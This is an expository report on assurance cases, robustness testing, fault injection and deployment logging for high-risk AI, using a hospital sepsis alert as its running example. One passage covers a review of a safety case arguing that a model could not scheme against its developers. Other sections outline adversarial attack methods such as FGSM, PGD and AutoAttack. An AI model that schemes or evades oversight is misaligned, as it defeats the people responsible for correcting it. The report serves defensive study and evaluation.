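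Stage 2 is the hardest to defend. The component has three safety requirements, the third being that it locates signs to within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single figure can rarely define safe performance, but then combine all three requirements into one figure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score mixes missed signs, false alarms and location errors, so a detector might reach 0.90 while missing too many signs. They accept that the developer must show that the threshold guarantees all three requirements. The pattern is useful because this step is written down, so a reviewer can ask for the proof.

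In the later stages, the team removes signs that British roads don't use, because the images come from Germany. It also adds synthetic images, because too few of the originals show heavy rain. The verification data are deliberately difficult, combining, for example, fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The car's computer can run only a compressed version of the model, so engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

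For the sepsis system, a missing blood result belongs in stage 2, as a condition under which the model must still perform, and in stage 6, where the wider system needs a way to detect that the result is missing and fall back on something else.

Other teams have used AMLAS for pedestrian braking, wildfire alerts and the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment. Stages 1 and 2 were a significant challenge for the AI Clinician because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. In a prostate cancer system, clinical use revealed a hazard that the design analysis had missed. The software correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. These projects show that people can apply AMLAS to real systems, but not that it makes the systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are now running case studies on its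 feasibility and the clarity of the safety cases it produces, not on its effect on safety.

### From safety to ethical goals

The top claim of an assurance case can be an ethical goal instead of a safety goal. Burr and Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, illustrate this with a hospital tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate. "The tool is fair" is too vague to argue for, so they reword the goal to name the tool, its users, its setting and the aim of advancing health equity, and then define each term. Claims about the system and the project support the goal, for example that an expert panel checked whether the data under-represent people with poor access to diagnosis. Evidence supports these claims, and a warrant explains why it does.

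In one example, the team trains the model under a mathematical fairness constraint. The warrant is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint after deliberation. This is a good reason to regard the choice as legitimate, but it doesn't show that the constraint improves anyone's care. Showing that would need a separate claim with evidence from patients.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a fuller template, called PRAISE. Its top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Three supporting arguments cover benefits, unjustified harm and human autonomy, and each produces a table of who gains or who bears the risk. A fourth argument, on justice, combines the tables to judge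 whether the distribution is fair. A fifth, on transparency, supports the others. In the paper's hypothetical robo-taxi service, the justice argument fails if human taxi drivers may lose their jobs and receive neither benefit nor compensation. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that many quantities in the tables, such as psychological harm, have no agreed measure.

Accountability gets less attention in both proposals. Burr and Leslie name it as a possible goal but work through fairness and explainability, while Porter and colleagues leave responsibility to a separate argument that they have yet to write. The form suits it well enough. Suppose the hospital claims that its lead sepsis clinician answers for the alert threshold. That claim needs at least four others:

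- the clinician has the authority to change the threshold
- the clinician receives the information needed to judge it
- someone independent regularly demands an explanation
- a poor explanation has consequences

The signed decision in the hospital's records supports only the first claim. The third claim is currently false because the clinician reviews their own work. The records contain no evidence for or against the fourth.

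### A small case for the laboratory feed

Suppose the provider traces the one slow recovery to a backlog of results, fixes the problem and repeats the ten disconnections, and all ten now meet both limits. Its safety case for a failure of the laboratory feed could look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The sepsis system remains acceptably safe for ward patients when the laboratory feed fails |
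| Context | This hospital's wards and the current software version; "fails" means that the connection drops |
| Assumption | Nurses who see the warning check patients by hand until normal scoring resumes |
| Strategy | Argue separately about resistance and recovery |
| Claim on resistance | A warning appears on every ward screen within five minutes, and no unmarked score appears in the meantime |
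| Claim on recovery | Normal scoring resumes within 60 minutes of the feed's return |
| Evidence for both claims | Ten disconnections in a test copy, all within the limits |
| Justification | The test copy runs the same software and settings as the wards |

In safety engineering, a defeater is a counter-argument that weakens or invalidates a claim. One defeater here is that the feed might stay connected but keep sending old results. For example, a fault in the laboratory's software could repeat yesterday's values all day. Because the connection would still be working, the sepsis system would give no warning and mark no scores. A patient whose blood results had worsened sharply overnight would get a reassuring score based on yesterday's sample.

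This defeats the top claim in any ordinary sense of "fails". The ten test results are still accurate, but every test simulated the same fault, a disconnection, so running a hundred more would not help. The weakness is in the context, where the provider defined failure as something it already knew how to test.

The provider could narrow the top claim to cover only dropped connections. That would be honest, but patients would remain exposed to old results, and someone would have to accept that risk openly. A proper repair starts with changing the software to check when the laboratory took each sample and treat an old result as missing. A clinician has to set the age limit, because a twelve-hour-old result may be normal for a stable patient.

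The repaired case then needs new evidence, starting with a list of the ways the feed has failed. This list should draw on the laboratory's records as well as the hospital's fault log, which has no weekend entries. The case also needs tests that inject old, partial and delayed results. Ten successes in ten runs would be weak support, because they rule out only failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 successes in 59 runs, and the limit applies only to faults like those in the tests. The case should also record problems that remain unsolved, such as a recent result filed under the wrong patient.

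*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a small drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their shared errors. The paper's example card records this reasoning next to the proposed remedy, which stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The remedy deals with glare but leaves the calibration problem largely untouched, and a reviewer can see this mismatch because both entries are on the same card.

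### Bias, confidence, cost and reviewers

People who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision. They also discuss Greenblatt, a critic from AI alignment, who argues that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper case gathers evidence about risks from the start of development, when the design can still change. This answers the complaint about timing, but evidence gathered early can still be one-sided.

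A better remedy for bias is to make authors search for defeaters and record them. Gohar and colleagues drew 16 criteria for such records from 46 publications. Each record shows who raised the defeater, why it matters, where it applies, what the team did about it and what risk remains. Teams should also keep the defeaters they reject, so that an auditor can check the reasons for rejecting them.

Authors can still cheat by listing trivial defeaters and omitting serious ones, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". Other defeaters are too vague, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." Language models can produce defeaters in bulk, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines the quality of 171 of them from two industrial cases. One is that nobody has analysed the inner workings of a car's radar and machine learning system. That complaint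 applies to most neural networks and gives engineers little to test, whereas the defeater about old blood results describes a specific fault that they could test with an experiment. Gohar and colleagues have tried their cards on two case studies and left user studies for later, so it isn't known whether the cards help teams find more serious flaws.

It is also hard to judge how much confidence a case deserves. If a top claim depends on five independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. But claims in a real case are seldom independent, and their probabilities are usually someone's opinion. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate such numbers to make a case look rigorous.

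Ranking the weak points is more useful than calculating a total. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. The reviewers found no analysis of how much confidence the claims needed. They recommend asking developers how confident they are in the top claim, or at least which parts they consider weakest. Reviewers should identify the weakest parts themselves before reading the developer's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. Any remaining doubt should have a risk assessment that somebody has accepted.

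The work an assurance case requires is a serious objection for a small provider. The two industrial cases behind the 171 defeaters have 317 nodes (a cruise control system) and 506 nodes (the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider). At 15 minutes a node, one reviewer would need about 127 hours to read the larger case, or more than three working weeks. Burr and Leslie reply that effort should be proportionate to risk, and that a case can reuse documents the team already has. Argument patterns also save time, although Paterson and colleagues caution that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. The hospital's small case would take an afternoon to read, but it covers only one kind of fault in one data feed.

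The result also depends on who reads the case. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the developer usually reviews its own case first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Reviewing takes considerable expertise, and reviewers can struggle with assumptions the case's writers made. The paper explores whether language models could do part of this work. They could check that every claim has support, but Gohar and colleagues note that biases from training can affect the defeaters such models propose. Independent review reduces the developer's influence but doesn't guarantee that the reviewers have the right knowledge. A machine learning specialist might never think of old results, which would probably occur to a laboratory technician within minutes. A hospital that relies on a reviewed case should therefore find out whether the reviewers were independent and what they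 knew about laboratories and wards.

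## Assurance through tests of resilience before release

To check whether the repaired sepsis software will notice old blood results, engineers can send some to a test copy and time the warning. This takes an afternoon and can settle much of what reviewers might otherwise argue about for a week. People who put measured tests first want assurance to rest on such results wherever possible. A regulator cannot enforce a requirement to withstand the loss of laboratory data until somebody states what to measure, under which fault and with what limit. The system then either meets the limit or fails, a second laboratory can repeat the test, and a hospital choosing between two products can compare their results.

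Tests can also show developers that they are wrong about their own systems. Researchers who build image classifiers to resist deliberate manipulation used to report scores from attacks they chose themselves, which were too weak. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran a standard set of stronger attacks, called AutoAttack, on more than 50 of these models. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that most of the published scores were more than ten percentage points too high. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes open benchmarks, argues that shared tests also widen access, because a start-up can use the same methods as a large company without paying licence fees.

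### From the AI Act to verification activities

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements that an assessor can check. Seven come from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines and include technical robustness and accountability. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The 11 requirements break down into 48 sub-requirements with 66 verification activities, each traced to a law, standard, audit manual or research article.

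Every activity is labelled by type and target. The type is either a control, which checks roles, documents and procedures, or a test, which measures how something behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. An assessor can use the labels to see, for example, that a provider has plenty of evidence about its processes but none about the product on the ward.

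Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and five of those come under technical robustness and safety. All five accountability activities are controls, which is reasonable because no measurement can establish that a manager will answer for a decision. The case for measured tests is therefore much stronger for resilience than for accountability. These are the seven activities for robustness and safety:

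| Sub-requirement | Activity | Type | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress testing | Test | Whether the system has faced extreme loads or unusual cases |
| Resilience and reliability | Drift detection | Test | Whether the organisation monitors changes in the data and evaluates their effects |
| Resilience and reliability | Chaos engineering | Test | Whether engineers have injected faults in a production-like environment |
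| Resilience and reliability | Fail-over architecture | Control | Whether spare components can take over after a failure |
| Robustness to attacks | Red teaming | Test | Whether testers have acted as attackers to find weaknesses |
| Fallback and fail-safe | Human fallback | Control | Whether the system can hand control to a person when it fails |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Model calibration | Test | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its performance |

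Most of these entries concern whether a test took place, not how well the system performed. A provider could stress-test the sepsis software until it failed, file the report and satisfy the first entry as worded. None gives a numerical measure or limit, and none covers recovery time. Human fallback counts as a control, so an assessor could confirm that the handover to nurses exists without testing it on a busy shift. Buscemi and colleagues describe the mapping as a shared structure, not a prescription, and expect each sector to add its own metrics.

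They try the mapping on software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. For the stress test, engineers ran baseline models under heavy simulated traffic, and for red teaming they used synthetic attacks, including manipulated timing messages. A person checks low-confidence detections. Other entries in the mapping are still instructions, such as ensuring that the system can revert to simpler rules if the main model fails. The case includes no fault injection and reports no test scores, so it shows that the mapping can organise evidence about a real system, but not that the system is resilient.

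### What the ISO standards contribute

Two ISO/IEC series describe methods in more detail. The 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, which most image and language systems use. The 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems in general.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Overview of existing methods | ISO published it in March 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Formal methods | ISO published it in July 2023 |
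| DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods | ISO closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026 |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | ISO published it in November 2025 |
| DTS 42119-3 | Analysis for verification and validation | ISO registered a second draft on 6 February 2026, after sending the first back to the committee |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | ISO registered the project in April 2025 |
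| TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text from prompts | ISO has approved the project, and a working group has prepared a draft |

Part 2 of the 24029 series covers mathematical proof that a network keeps a stated property for every input in a defined region. Part 3 covers sampling, which can explore far more conditions but proves nothing about the ones it misses. ISO's (2025) draft of part 3 is more useful for most providers because it describes a whole procedure. The organisation first documents the disturbances to test and the system's domain, which is the range of inputs and conditions it is intended for. It sets and justifies a threshold for each measure before the assessment. It then gathers representative data, tests the disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations, and compares the results with the thresholds.

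The draft keeps the untestable phrase "under any circumstances" in its definition of robustness but makes up for it by requiring a documented domain. However, it leaves the thresholds to the organisation, and none of its measures covers recovery. It also applies only to neural networks, so it would not cover a sepsis model built from decision trees.

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series applies the established ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI and has organisations choose tests according to the risks of each system. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) lists data quality tests, model tests and measures of test coverage among its contents. SGS sells such testing, so it has a reason to promote the series. The future part on red teaming may matter more for resilience, but it is at an early stage.

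### Accuracy under changed inputs

The simplest measure is the drop in performance. Engineers run the model on ordinary test data, change the inputs in a specified way, run it again on the same records and subtract the second result from the first. Dividing the difference by the original figure gives the relative drop. In the earlier example, the sepsis alert catches 80% of cases normally and 70% without blood results, so the relative drop is 12.5%. The same result is a 50% rise in missed cases, from 20 in every 100 to 30. A provider will prefer the first figure and a critic the second, so it makes sense to specify the measure as well as the limit in advance.

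ISO's draft describes a test that uses two versions of each record, differing only in the disturbance. To measure the effect of missing blood results, the hospital's engineers would take complete records, delete the blood results from a copy of each and compare the two sets of scores. This is better than comparing patients who had blood tests with patients who didn't, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well, so those two groups differ in more than their data.

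Disturbances can also interact. Suppose noisy pulse readings alone lower the share of cases caught from 80% to 78%, and missing blood results alone lower it to 70%. Adding the two losses predicts 68% when both occur. But if the model relies on pulse whenever it has no blood results, the true figure might be 58%, which only a test of both disturbances together would reveal.

A second measure in the draft is the failure rate. Engineers make a change that should not affect the output, such as adding one beat a minute to a patient's pulse, and count how often the alert switches on or off. This test needs no record of who really had sepsis, so it is easy to run on thousands of patients. However, a model that never raised an alert would score perfectly, so a low failure rate is useful only alongside evidence that the model catches sepsis.

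### Worst-case accuracy within a bound

Worst-case accuracy measures how well a model performs against an attacker who finds its weakest point, which random noise seldom hits. Engineers set a bound on how far an input may change, and the model gets credit for a test case only if its answer stays correct under every change within that bound.

Nobody can try every change, so engineers use attack algorithms. The Fast Gradient Sign Method calculates which small change to each input value would most increase the model's error, then makes all those changes in one step. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and the final score is the share of cases the model still gets right after all four.

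Models are easy to compare on this kind of test when everyone uses the same bound. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 models that researchers had tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with a bound of 8/255. This bound allows each colour value in a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most eight steps. Results for a different bound or set of images are not directly comparable with these.

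The choice of attack also affects the result. One defended CIFAR-10 model in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) classifies 86.36% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy is 60.44% under the mildest attack and 48.10% under the most damaging, a relative drop of 30% or 44% depending on which attack the tester reports. A 2024 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, then 42.25% when researchers adapted the attack to that model's defence. Scores like these are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack can only lower them.

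Attackers are the only concern for Scania's software, so a worst-case test is clearly appropriate. Few people have a reason to manipulate a sepsis score, but the hospital could still use the method by limiting input changes to its instruments' measurement error. The result would estimate how well the alert performs if every error fell in the most harmful direction, which is pessimistic but relevant to patients close to the threshold.

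### A certified radius from randomised smoothing

Certification replaces the search for harmful changes with a guarantee that none exists within a certain distance of an input. Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one. It treats the original model as a black box, so, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, it works with any classifier. Engineers make many copies of one input, add random noise to each and run the model on all of them. The class that receives the most votes becomes the answer of a new, smoothed classifier:

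g(x) = the class c that maximises P[f(x + z) = c], where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the original model, x the input and z the noise, which has standard deviation σ in every direction. If the winning class has probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition: a small change to the input can alter the original model's answer completely, but it barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't move the vote very far.

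Engineers estimate p from a finite number of votes, so to be cautious they use a lower confidence limit in its place. Suppose the hospital rescales each measurement so that one unit is its standard deviation across patients, and sets σ to 0.25. For one patient, 900 of 1,000 noisy copies produce an alert. The 95% lower limit for p is about 0.88, which gives a radius of about 0.3. No combination of changes with a total length below 0.3 can switch off this patient's alert, whatever causes them.

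That guarantee is strong but narrow. If the patient's lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in sepsis, is two standard deviations above average and the software replaces a missing result with the average, the input moves by two units, almost seven times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the fault that killed the patient in the earlier example. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the hospital would have to run the noisy vote for every score on the ward to benefit from it.

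For a whole test set, engineers report certified accuracy. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) calculates this as the share of cases that the model classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as a chosen value. The share falls as the chosen radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes older CIFAR-10 results in which a 2020 method, using a different kind of noise and distance, certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0.

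Large radii also require many votes. If all 200 noisy copies agree, the lower limit for p is 98.5% and the radius can't exceed 2.17σ. If all 100,000 copies agree, the maximum is 4.01σ, so using 500 times as many copies less than doubles the maximum radius. Certifying the 50,000 images of a standard ImageNet test set with up to 100,000 copies each took over 1,500 hours of GPU time, according to *RRISE* (2026). The Laplace-bridged method speeds up certification almost tenfold by replacing much of the sampling with calculation.

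For the same model and bound, attack tests and certificates together give a range for the true worst-case accuracy, which lies between the certified figure and the figure under attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two figures for a system that detects network attacks and finds gaps of up to 30 percentage points. Some of the gap comes from using only 200 noisy copies, and some from comparing figures based on different distance measures and different sets of cases. When the gap is this wide, a regulator can't tell whether the model is fragile or just hard to certify.

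### Fault injection on the sepsis system

All these measures concern a model's numerical inputs. Fault injection breaks part of the system around the model and tracks the effects over time, so it can measure recovery as well as resistance. Buscemi and colleagues trace the practice to a 2016 article on chaos engineering by Basiri and colleagues and specify a test environment that resembles live operation.

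Engineers first record normal operation in a test copy and write down the limits. They then cause the fault, note when a warning has reached every ward screen, remove the fault and note when normal scoring resumes. The time to detect runs from the start of the fault to the warning, and the time to recover from the removal of the fault to normal scoring. They also count the harm done in between, such as scores that appear without a mark.

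In the fault that defeated the provider's safety case, the laboratory feed stays connected but repeats old results. The limits are still five minutes for the warning, with no unmarked scores before it, and 60 minutes for recovery. The provider has already changed the software to treat any blood result more than 24 hours old as missing.

In the first test, engineers freeze the feed for eight hours. At the start, the ages of the patients' latest results are spread evenly between zero and 24 hours, so only a third of these results pass the age limit before the test ends. The system produces about 48 scores in that time, of which only about eight carry a mark. No general warning appears because each result expires separately. The test shows that the repair is far too slow.

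The provider adds a second check, in which the laboratory's computer sends a message with the current time every minute and the software warns all wards when the newest message is more than three minutes old. A frozen feed repeats old messages, so the software can detect the fault from their times. Engineers run the new test five times at each of four fault lengths. The laboratory produces 400 results an hour and holds them until the feed returns. The software can then process 1,000 an hour while 400 new ones keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by 600 an hour.

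| Length of fault | Time to detect | Backlog when the feed returns | Time to recover | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2–4 minutes | 200 results | 20 minutes | Yes |
| 1 hour | 2–4 minutes | 400 results | 40 minutes | Yes |
| 2 hours | 2–4 minutes | 800 results | 80 minutes | No |
| 4 hours | 2–4 minutes | 1,600 results | 160 minutes | No |

Detection now works, but any score produced in the first few minutes would still be unmarked, so the software should hold scores back until it has received a current message. Recovery meets its limit only for faults shorter than 90 minutes. The ten earlier disconnections all passed because each lasted half an hour. To fix this, the software can process the newest result for each patient first and leave the rest of the backlog for later.

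A four-hour fault and its recovery last 400 minutes, during which the system produces about 40 scores without current blood results. Based on the earlier figures for the alert, this adds 0.2 missed cases on average. The nurses also know to check patients by hand. The 40 unmarked scores in the first test were more dangerous because the nurses had no warning. If the hospital can improve only the time to detect or the time to recover, it should improve the time to detect.

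### How many trials a pass needs

Five runs at each length are enough to find a backlog that builds up every time. They provide very little evidence about rare failures. Suppose the hospital wants to show that the warning fails in fewer than 1% of disconnections. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, that chance must be 5% or less:

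0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The hospital therefore needs 299 independent trials with no failures. If its plan allows one failure, it needs 473. To show a rate below 0.1% with no failures, it needs 2,995.

ISO's draft on statistical methods has no such calculation. It counts a system as robust when the measured failure rate is below the threshold, so the ten disconnections without a failure would satisfy a limit of 1%, because their measured rate is zero. Anyone who adopts the draft should add a minimum number of trials or compare the threshold with the upper confidence limit instead of the measured rate.

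A strict test will also reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Its provider will be tempted to run the whole test again. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing one attempt but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The test file must therefore include every attempt, and an auditor should compare it with the test server's own records.

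The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose engineers run 23 disconnections a night for 13 nights, for a total of 299. If the outcome depends entirely on the state of the server that night, all 23 trials pass or fail together and the hospital effectively has only 13 trials. Thirteen passes rule out only failure rates above 21%. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between trials on the same night makes the 299 trials equivalent to roughly 93 independent ones, which rule out rates above about 3%. Restarting the server between trials, varying the load and spreading the trials over more nights would all help.

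Unrepresentative trials can do more damage, because running more of them doesn't help. Suppose the warning always works at night but fails in 10% of disconnections during the morning rush, when 30% of real disconnections happen, so that the true failure rate is 3%. A team that tests only at night could run 10,000 trials without a failure and report a rate below 0.03%. ISO's draft guards against this by requiring data that represent the domain and a separate comparison with the threshold for each part of it. If the hospital divides the day into four periods and sets a 1% threshold for each, it needs 299 trials per period, or 1,196 in total.

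### Disturbances that nobody foresaw

Critics of this approach point out that engineers test only what they have thought of, as when the provider tested lost connections but overlooked old results.

A test can reproduce the effect of a failure without anyone knowing its cause. A missing lactate result affects the model in the same way whether a cable failed, an analyser broke or a clerk mistyped a patient number. If the model has 12 inputs, there are 12 ways to lose one of them and 66 ways to lose two, so engineers can try them all. They can do the same with inputs that are late, repeated or in the wrong units. These tests cover many causes that engineers would never have listed.

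ISO's draft includes techniques from reliability engineering that search for failures and estimate how likely a model is to violate a property, without anyone choosing the disturbance beforehand. They divide up the range of possible inputs, concentrate on rare events, and produce an example of any failure they find. A certificate goes further because it covers every possible change within its radius. The draft also has organisations use failures in the field to identify new kinds of disturbance.

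These replies substantially weaken the objection for faults in data, but a search covers only the space someone defined. Attackers can move outside it, and *Auto-ART* describes a proposal that defences should keep adapting to new types of attack instead of resisting only the known ones. Changes in people are even harder to test. After three months of forty alerts a shift, nurses may dismiss the warning about the laboratory feed as quickly as any other alert. A test copy has no tired nurses, so the warning would appear on time in all 299 trials, but the trials would not measure whether anyone acted on it.

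## Assurance through logging, monitoring and recovery in operation

A hospital can learn whether tired nurses act on a warning only by observing the wards. People who put monitoring first argue that the whole system also has to be observed in use. After release, the data drift, the provider updates the model, and nurses work out which alerts they can ignore. Each change makes the earlier test results less relevant, and only fresh evidence can show by how much, as American hospitals discovered with a widely used sepsis model.

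Accountability also depends on records made while the system is in use. A month after a patient's death, a nurse may not remember what the screen showed, and the provider may have replaced the model.

Developers have to revise what a system logs while it is in use. According to the draft ISO/IEC logging standard (2025), they can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is important changes with users and conditions.

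### What a log must hold

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know the model's input, version and output, how people responded, and when all this happened. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, lists the following for each log entry: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It treats missing version information as a separate fault, because nobody can reproduce a score without knowing which version produced it. The record for one sepsis score could look like this:

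| What the log holds | Example | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 on 3 March, with the time zone | Provider and hospital, on synchronised clocks |
| Version | Model 5.0, its unit-conversion software and the alert threshold | Provider |
| Input | The 12 values the model received, with any missing or filled-in values marked | Provider |
| Output | The risk score, and whether it raised an alert | Provider |
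| Human action | A named nurse opened the score at 02:20 and called a doctor at 02:26 | Hospital |
| Link | A score number that appears in both logs | Provider and hospital |

The AI Act similarly divides responsibility for logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The combined record is reliable only if entries from the two sets of logs can be matched correctly. If the provider's and deployer's clocks differ by ten minutes, for example, the combined log may show a nurse dismissing an alert before it appeared.

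The input entry should store the values the model received, not just a pointer to the patient's record, because the laboratory may correct that record the next day. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act into questions for developers of hiring software, also asks whether anyone would detect unauthorised changes to the log or deletions from it. This matters here because the provider and the hospital each hold records that could show them to be at fault.

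*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12 without supporting the human oversight that Article 14 requires. For example, an entry stating that a nurse acknowledged an alert at 02:16 proves that somebody pressed a button, but not that the screen showed the nurse any reason to act or offered any way to override the score. To establish that, the hospital would need to log what the screen displayed and which options it offered.

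### What the two draft standards require

Two standards on logging are close to completion. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI systems in general, and the European prEN 18229-1 builds on it to support the AI Act. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026 and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The requirements below come from earlier public drafts, so the details may change.

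The ISO/IEC draft makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log. It groups the triggers into operation (such as a software error or an unusual input), automated monitoring (such as a sign of drift) and human oversight (such as a person stepping in). The provider must justify its choice of events and the accuracy of its timestamps, and must specify what happens when the log's memory is full. This last requirement matters because a system that overwrites its oldest entries would destroy evidence during a long incident, when it writes the most.

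When an error occurs, the log must also record the response. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the failed operation, retries, fallback, notices to users, escalation and recovery steps. From these entries, the hospital can measure how long detection and recovery take in real failures and compare those times with the results from the test copy.

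CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs for its purpose. Traceability here means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to verify that the system operated as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This is narrower than being able to reconstruct a particular decision on a hospital ward, because a log could meet the requirement without identifying the nurse involved.

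Two other provisions suit the hospital better. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, so a laboratory message that never arrives counts as one. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must also keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. A family might not complain about a death until a year later, when a provider that kept logs for only the legal minimum of six months would no longer have the relevant ones.

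### Drift with and without known outcomes

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that such methods capture a fall in performance directly but need the true outcome, or label, for each case. Other methods need no labels because they compare the distribution of current data with that of earlier data, but some of the shifts they find are harmless.

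Labels take time to accumulate. Suppose the share of sepsis cases that the alert catches falls from 80% to 70%. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall needs about 109 confirmed cases. The hospital has about 50 cases a week, so it would wait just over two weeks, plus the time doctors take to confirm each diagnosis. If confirmation takes another two weeks, the alert will have missed about 20 additional cases by the time the hospital can run the test.

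The alert also affects the labels. A patient who receives antibiotics after an alert may never develop clear sepsis, which makes a useful alert look false. A patient without an alert may never have the tests that would reveal a missed case, which makes the model look better than it is.

Researchers have looked for ways to detect harmful drift without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, an algorithm that uses disagreement between models as a warning sign and is designed to ignore harmless shifts. It worked on image and healthcare data, but its detection rate varied between runs and it needed careful tuning. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan (2025) adapts statistical process control, which factories use to detect production problems, and reports promising results in simulations.

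No monitoring method that works without outcome data can find every kind of drift. If a new treatment changes which patients later develop sepsis but not their readings at the time of scoring, the drift can be detected only from the outcomes.

### The population stability index

Banks met the problem of late labels long ago, because a borrower may take a year to default. Their usual tool is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide a variable into bins and compare each bin's current share of cases, p, with its share when they developed the model, q:

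PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

Suppose the hospital sorts its patients' lactate results into three bands. During development, 50% were low, 30% medium and 20% high. Last week, 40% were low, 30% medium and 30% high.

| Lactate band | q | p | (p − q) · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 |

The customary PSI thresholds come from a text by Lewis, reviewed in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). A PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. The hospital's PSI of 0.06 would therefore raise no concern, even though the share of patients with high lactate has grown by half.

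These thresholds are rules of thumb that ignore the number of cases and the number of bins, both of which affect how large the PSI gets by chance. When nothing has changed, the number of cases multiplied by the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With three bins and 1,000 patients, chance alone produces a PSI above 0.006 only 5% of the time, so a PSI of 0.06 is clear evidence of a real change. With three bins and 50 patients on a single ward, the corresponding limit is 0.12, so 0.06 would be little evidence of one. With ten equal bins and 100 patients, the PSI exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time when nothing has changed.

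Significance tests err in the opposite direction when samples are large, flagging changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 bank customers whose split between men and women moves from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, although few bankers would care about the change. They propose measuring the change with a weighted effect size, and suggest that values above 0.1 matter in practice. The lactate figures score 0.15, so this rule flags a shift that the PSI rule does not. The 0.1 limit isn't much better justified than the PSI limit, since it comes from the paper's own numerical examples.

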